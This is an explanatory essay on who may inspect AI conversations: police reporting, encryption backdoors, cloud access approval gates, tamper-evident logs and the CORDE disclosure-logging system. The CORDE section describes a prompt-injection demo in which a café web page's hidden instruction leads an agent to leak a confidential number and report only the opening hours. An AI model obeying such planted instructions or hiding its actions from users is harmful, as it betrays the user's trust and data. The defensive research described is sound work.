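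Automated scanning creates another difficulty. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's system had matched a user's email attachments to known abuse images, but no Google employee had opened them. A federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open them, but other appeals courts have disagreed. A provider that sends the police an automated flag should therefore tell them if no employee has viewed the content, and the police should then consider getting a warrant before opening it.

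Providers largely decide for themselves whether to report potential violence to the police. OpenAI changed its practice because of the Tumbler Ridge case, in which it had banned the future attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police. In a letter to the Canadian government in February 2026, the company said it had made its criteria more flexible so that it could report a user who had not named a target, a method and a time. It also said it would consult experts in mental health and behaviour, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, and try harder to detect banned users who return, having found that the attacker had opened a second account. OpenAI said it would have reported the first account under the new criteria.

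That last statement is easier to make after a shooting. It doesn't show how many harmless people OpenAI would have reported to the police under the same criteria, or whether officers who already knew the attacker would have acted differently. OpenAI could usefully publish the number of reports it makes on its own initiative and how many the police found worth following up.

Reporting every banned user to the police would be wrong. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 of those bans on appeal. Automatic reporting would have sent the police the holders of those 42,000 accounts too. It would be better to look for signs of a real plan, such as an identifiable victim, a weapon the user is trying to get, or a return to the same subject after a ban. Someone trained in assessing threats should read enough of the conversation to rule out fiction or a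 clumsy joke. If the danger seems imminent, the provider should call the police at once and send only what they need to find the person at risk.

If the flag concerns a business customer such as the hospital, the customer can usually find out faster who was typing, so it should make the report unless it doesn't answer or the person answering may be the suspect.

### The dispute over exceptional access

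All of this assumes that the provider can read the data. Exceptional access is the proposal that companies should build a way for the authorities to read data even where encryption would otherwise prevent everybody from doing so.

Its supporters argue that when a judge has found good reason to search but the company cannot comply with the warrant, a product designer has in effect decided which crimes the police can investigate. Victims of child abuse, they add, never agreed to that. In 2018 two officials from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proposed a narrower method than a master key. The messaging company would silently add an investigator to a suspect's chat and leave the encryption in place.

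The best-known reply is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and other computer security experts. They argued that giving the authorities access undoes good practice, such as deleting keys after use so that a later theft exposes nothing earlier. It also makes systems more complex, and so more prone to flaws, and creates a store of keys that criminals and foreign spies would want. They also warned that a company that opens its system for one government will find it hard to refuse another. The British proposal avoids the store of keys, but it would still make other governments' demands hard to refuse, and it requires software that misleads users about who is in the conversation.

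Client-side scanning is meant to avoid breaking encryption by checking material on the user's device before it is sent. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos bound for its cloud storage with a list of known abuse images, and that employees would review an account after about 30 matches. Within weeks researchers had produced harmless pictures that the system counted as matches. *Bugs in Our Pockets*, which shares many authors with *Keys Under Doormats*, then argued that the same software could search for anything a government added to the list. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

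In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups belonging to users anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption setting from Britain instead of building the access, and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported a new demand limited to British users, who had already lost the setting. American pressure may have protected users elsewhere.

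### A provider that does not hold the keys

A provider can't hand over text it can't decrypt, but it usually has other data about the user. When a US grand jury demanded a user's data from Signal in 2016, the messaging service could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected. An AI company that uses private inference would normally have more, including billing records, usage counts and any safety signals. A signal such as "flagged twice for cyberattacks, high severity" could interest a detective even without the conversation.

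The police can also go to whoever has the decryption keys. If the hospital stores its own encrypted logs, they can serve a warrant on the hospital. If the security chief is the suspect, investigators could ask the provider to preserve its index and signals before anyone approaches the hospital.

The law is less clear on whether a government can make the provider change its software. British law lets the government order a company to remove encryption that the company itself applied, if this is practicable. In 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI unlocked it another way before a higher court could decide. A 2003 case may help AI companies. A federal appeals court held that the FBI could not make a company turn its in-car assistance system into a listening device, because doing so disabled the service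 the driver had paid for.

Attestation makes secret compliance harder, because a hospital that accepts only approved versions of the software would refuse to connect to a version with an added police module. A government could respond by ordering the provider to pass the change off as a routine update, or by ordering the outside reviewer to sign it, though a reviewer in another country would be harder to compel. A nondisclosure order might stop the provider and reviewer from explaining the change, but it could not hide that the software had changed.

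### How far the comparison with messaging goes

Much of this law and argument developed around letters, phone calls and messages, which a company carries from one person to another. An AI system is itself the recipient. It answers messages and sometimes acts on them, and its provider chose how it would behave.

The security arguments about encrypted messaging apply almost unchanged to AI conversations. A key that opens every hospital's AI conversations would be as attractive to a thief as one that opens every WhatsApp chat. A classifier that looks for weapons can be changed to look for protesters, wherever it runs. If Britain can order a change to an AI service, so can a government that jails its critics. A chatbot conversation may deserve even more protection than a message, because people use chatbots to think aloud, while they write messages for someone else to read.

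The argument that a phone company only carries its customers' messages does not apply to an AI provider. A phone company can't block one dangerous sentence without listening to the call, but a model has to process every request anyway and can decline to help without reporting it to anyone. Refusals can therefore prevent much of the harm at the moment of the request, which weakens the case for giving police access to everything users say. Providers also have a weaker claim that misuse is none of their business, since their own product would have written the harmful output, such as malicious code.

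When two people plan a crime by message, either of them can later show the police the conversation. When a user plans one with a chatbot, the user may be the only person who knows about it, and the log may be the only record. That makes police access to the log more valuable. Access to people's diaries would be valuable for the same reason, but few people would accept a duty to file copies of their diaries with the authorities.

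The comparison is weakest for an agent's actions. If the hospital's agent deletes appointments or enters another company's network, investigators need to know what it did and why, much as they would need a lift's maker to explain a fall even if passengers had been talking inside. An action log can also expose information about patients, but a provider or deployer can keep a record of commands, permissions and affected systems separately from the conversations, with codes in place of names. Investigators could then use a narrower order to establish what the agent did, and ask for the clerk's words only if the record left the cause in doubt.

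## Checking that inspectors stayed within their authority

A warrant, contract or consent setting can limit an inspection to one account and one night, but the hospital needs a way to check afterwards that the inspector stayed within that limit. It would want to know who looked, what they opened and why. Cloud companies have long faced the same questions when their engineers need a customer's data to repair a fault. Microsoft and Google let customers approve each access.

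### Customer Lockbox and Access Approval

Suppose the hospital reports a fault in a service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and an engineer can't fix it with ordinary tools. Microsoft handles this through a consent gate called Customer Lockbox. The engineer first requests temporary permission through an internal system. The system checks how much data the request covers and how securely the engineer has logged in, and it may also require a manager's approval. If the repair needs direct access to the hospital's data, the system emails the hospital's chosen approver, who can read the original support ticket before approving or denying the request. The hospital's log records the request and the decision.

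A separate version for Microsoft 365, the company's office software, covers conversations with its AI assistant, Copilot. Its log also lists what the engineer did after approval, with the time and network address. But it identifies the engineer only as "Microsoft Operator", and the field for the affected item is blank in the documented format. The hospital could see that somebody at Microsoft had acted, but it might need Microsoft's help to find out who had read which conversation.

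Google's equivalent is Access Approval. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, customers can detect forged requests because Google signs each request cryptographically, and they can revoke an approval at any time. An approval may still cover more than the customer expects, because any Google employee with the same reason and location can use it, not only the one who asked, according to Google Cloud's *Approving Access Approval requests*. Approving access to a folder also gives access to everything inside it.

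| | Customer Lockbox for Azure | Customer Lockbox for Microsoft 365 | Google's Access Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer before the request lapses | 4 days | 12 hours | 14 days, or less if the request expires sooner |
| How long access lasts | The period stated in the request | At most 4 hours | Until the date the customer sets, or until the reason no longer applies |
| What the customer's log shows | The request and the decision | The decision and the engineer's actions | The employee's type of job and country, the data affected, and the reason |
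| What can bypass the customer | Emergencies, security and abuse investigations, accidental exposure, legal demands | Legal demands | Urgent outages, legal demands, automated systems |

In all three systems, the customer's silence counts as a refusal. As with safety alerts, the hospital should name a second approver in case the first is the suspect. It should do this in advance, because Azure ignores approvers appointed after it starts processing a request.

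The exceptions to customer approval matter most for AI inspections. Microsoft does not ask for approval through Customer Lockbox for Azure when it urgently needs to investigate a security or abuse incident. The hospital could therefore refuse a routine repair but might be unable to refuse an inspection after the night-time alarm. Google's published exceptions do not mention abuse reviews by its staff, so a customer may be able to refuse one.

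Google used to leave urgent accesses out of the approval history. Google Cloud's *Anatomy of an Access Approval request* explains that Google now lists them as "auto-approved", so customers can count them and ask about them. Google turns off automatic approval for customers that use certain European data controls.

Even a customer with a complete approval history cannot be sure that nobody else looked. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists cases that produce no entry in Google's separate access log, including access that the law forbids Google to disclose and access by its standard automated systems. When there is an entry, a "data read" label means that the employee had permission to read customer data, whether or not they read any, according to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*. The label "Support Agent" means that the access was by an AI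 system.

These approval gates can slow repairs. Google Cloud warns that support may take much longer, that its service guarantees do not cover disruption caused by waiting for approval, and that projects needing high availability should not use the gate. A hospital might accept these delays for archived conversations but not for the agent that books appointments.

Coverage also varies by product. Microsoft includes OpenAI among the Azure services that Customer Lockbox supports. In Power Platform, its set of tools for building business applications, Microsoft excludes features that run on Azure OpenAI from Customer Lockbox unless their documentation says otherwise.

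### Why the company's own log is not enough

Microsoft and Google write the logs that customers use to check on them. A dishonest company could leave out an entry or delete one later. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, often by storing in each entry a hash of the previous one. If someone alters entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 6.

But a company that controls the whole log could rewrite every later entry too, and the false version would be consistent. Customers can detect this if they have kept a copy of an earlier hash. They still can't detect a split view, in which the company keeps two logs from the start, one with the real entries and one to show the customer.

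### CORDE: writing down each disclosure before it happens

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called CORDE that addresses both problems. It runs the AI service inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and keeps everything derived from a user's data there by default, including summaries and search queries. The service may release data only after it records the exact content, the recipient and a stated reason in a log that the user can read. Shiina and colleagues call this "confine or declare".

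CORDE logs each disclosure before it happens. When the hospital's agent wants to look up a clinic's address, the service first sends the full search query to the log, which runs in a second TEE. The service sends the query out only after the log has stored the entry and returned a confirmation. The same rule applies when the provider wants a report on a suspected fault, so the provider can't take the data first and decide later whether to record it.

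The programming library behind CORDE labels each piece of data with the user it came from. Software can send labelled data out only by calling a function that makes the log entry, and each entry allows one disclosure, to the recipient it names. A program also searched about 41,600 low-level instructions in the agent's code for ways around this rule, which took less than eight minutes. The researchers had to trust some components without this check, including the software that runs the model.

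To prevent a split view, CORDE ties the service to one log. Each log creates its own signing key pair inside its TEE, and the private key never leaves it. Before the hospital sends any letters, its computer uses attestation to check the AI service's software and learn the public key of the log the service writes to. The service cannot switch logs while running.

Suppose the provider runs two logs, A and B. The hospital's service writes to A, but the provider shows the hospital B, which contains no entries. Attestation alone would not expose the deception, because both logs run the approved program. With CORDE, the hospital's computer already has A's public key. B can't produce a signature that matches that key, so the hospital sees an error instead of an empty log. Two customers may have different logs without any deception, as long as each reads the log its own service writes to.

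The hospital must also be able to tell whether it has received every entry. The log numbers each user's entries from 1. When the hospital asks for its records, its computer sends a random number, and the log signs it along with the latest entry's number. If the latest is 40, the hospital needs all 40 entries, each with a valid signature. The provider can't remove entry 23 without leaving a gap, and it can't reuse an old answer because the random number wouldn't match.

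The provider could also try to get around the log by stopping the service and using a copy of it, connected to log B, to open the hospital's saved conversations. CORDE prevents this by giving log A control of the decryption key, which it releases only to approved software that writes to log A.

### A leak and an investigation without reading the secret

Shiina and colleagues demonstrated CORDE with invented data. A user gave an AI agent a confidential reference number and asked it not to send the number to outside services. The user then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to put the number in a web address and open it without telling the user. The agent obeyed and reported only that the café opened from 7 am to 7 pm.

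CORDE did not stop the leak, but the log contained the full web address, including the secret number. The user could then report the problem to the provider with the number blacked out. A second AI agent, working inside the TEE, read the saved conversation and traced the instruction to the web page. Its report, which did not contain the number, reached the provider only after the log had recorded the text.

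The hospital could use the same method after its alarm. The provider would ask what caused the suspicious requests, and both would receive the same short report. However, the investigating model chose what to black out, and no separate software enforced its choice. If the model included a patient's name by mistake, the provider would see it, though the hospital would have proof of the disclosure in its own copy.

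The reason recorded in the log for the café leak was "execute the model-selected external tool". This was true but did not help the user judge whether the disclosure was justified. A provider that records "safety review" for every disclosure would meet the software's requirements but tell the hospital almost nothing.

### The tests and the assumptions behind CORDE

Shiina and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, a downloadable model, on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in Microsoft's cloud. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. They ran each of the 723 tasks once with CORDE and once without it. The average time was 153.66 seconds without CORDE and 154.34 seconds with it, an increase of 0.44%. All 13,402 requests that the simulated services received matched an entry in the log.

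The system without CORDE also ran in a TEE, so the 0.44% excludes any delay from the TEE. The percentage also depends on how long the rest of the work takes. CORDE spent about 0.8 seconds per task writing entries, while the model took more than two minutes. With a model that made the same requests in 15 seconds, the slowdown would be about 5%. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks, with or without CORDE, so the researchers have yet to measure the delay for an agent that usually succeeds.

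CORDE's guarantees depend on several assumptions.

- The TEE hardware works as promised. The design does not cover attacks that infer secrets from timing or from the processor's behaviour.
- Somebody competent has reviewed the code, since attestation only identifies it.
- The provider avoids cheating that users could detect. It could, for example, write an entry in a code that only it can read. Shiina and colleagues assume that it would not, because the entry would remain as evidence.
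- Users read the log.

The last assumption may be the hardest to meet. AppWorld's agent made about 18.5 outside requests per task. At that rate, a hospital with 20,000 sessions a month would collect about 370,000 entries, far too many for its staff to read, so it would need software to list the requests sent to the provider or to unfamiliar recipients. Customers who read their logs only occasionally can still protect others if the cheating is widespread. If a provider improperly took data from 100 customers and each had an independent 5% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one would notice would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the provider took data only from the hospital, the chance would be 5%.

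CORDE also conflicts with some safety work. Users can read an entry as soon as the log stores it, so a thief using the hospital's account might learn of an investigation before it finished. The design does not cover data combined from several users, which a provider may need to detect a campaign spread across customers. CORDE could work alongside safety signals, since the hospital would have a record of every signal the provider received.

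### Anthropic's controls on its reviewers

Anthropic's log of its reviewers' access protects customers from curious reviewers, but in most cases only Anthropic can read it. Anthropic calls the log "tamper-proof" because reviewers can't alter it, but customers without their own access logs have to trust that Anthropic doesn't alter it either.

Anthropic's public policy no longer includes the June restrictions on copying and exporting, which The Context's *Mythos Has a Hidden Price* (2026) records, or the July reference to a technical white paper. The restrictions may still apply, but a customer that relied on them should ask for written confirmation.

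A provider that lets people read flagged material would ideally use both a reviewer log and CORDE, because they record different things. CORDE can show the exact words that reached the provider, but not which employees read them afterwards. Anthropic's log can show that a particular reviewer opened a conversation, though it can't show what the reviewer later repeated to a colleague.

Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's own staff review flags, so the hospital's log is the important record of who opened which conversations. A clerk who suspects a manager of reading old conversations would depend on the hospital to check that log. The hospital's data protection officer could compare the log with the flags each month and look for unflagged conversations that someone opened.

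### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

In *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (September 2026), Cox reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and criticise the replies. The contractors checked the quality of the answers, for example whether ChatGPT flattered users or talked as if it were human. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), this work was separate from that of the teams that look for threats and self-harm.

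OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI's policy allows authorised staff and service providers to read content to improve its models, and consumers can opt out of having their conversations used for this purpose.

OpenAI could therefore point to a term that allowed the conversations to be read, but many users probably did not expect it. One person who worked with the conversations told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing them. A user who accepted human review to prevent violence might object to a stranger grading the tone of a conversation about divorce.

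The term "anonymised" may also overstate how anonymous the data is. Tech Times UK reports that contractors allegedly received a summary of what ChatGPT had stored about the user, including hobbies, background and possibly location. These details could identify someone in a small town even if the conversation contained no name.

Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it, like OpenAI, uses human review to improve its models. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Meta limits what its contractors see, but that some may see certain personal information when they work on personalising its AI.

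A company that removes users' names from conversations may no longer know whom to notify when someone reads one. It could solve this by first adding a note to the user's account, such as "selected for quality review on 3 September". Users could then see how often their conversations were selected and decide whether to opt out.

### A checklist for judging an inspection

An outside reviewer should choose a few inspections and follow each one from authorisation to deletion. The reviewer should compare the inspector's log with the customer's records, the notices the provider sent, and any reports that quote the inspected material.

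| Check | What the records should show | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Authority named | The consent, contract term, statute or order, dated before the first access | The reason is only "safety", or the approval is later than the first access |
| Scope fixed | The account, dates, type of data and purpose | The approval covers one night, but the log shows conversations from the month before |
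| Access logged | The person, the item, the time and the action, in numbered entries | Entry 41 is followed by 43, or a report quotes a conversation that nobody appears to have opened |
| Affected party told | A dated notice to someone able to object | The only notice went to the suspect, or the provider relied on its general privacy policy |
| Delay justified | A specific danger, the name of whoever approved the delay, and an end date | Staff renew the delay every month with the same sentence, or send no notice after a secrecy order ends |
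| Appeal open | The complaint, the evidence considered, the decision and any correction | The original inspector decided the appeal, or staff deleted the evidence before anyone heard it |
| Independent review | A sample chosen by the reviewer from the full log, with findings and deadlines for repairs | The company chose the sample, or the same finding returns each year |

Suppose the provider's record of the hospital inspection shows that at 2.40 am a manager approved access to one night of tool actions. The reviewer had opened the first file at 2.25 am and went on to read 60 conversations from the previous month. The provider then notified only the security chief, who was a suspect. Even if every entry in the log is accurate, the inspection fails on authority, scope and notice. The hospital could ask the provider to delete what it took from the 60 conversations, notify the privacy officer,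 and have someone outside the safety team check whether the same reviewer had done this to other customers.
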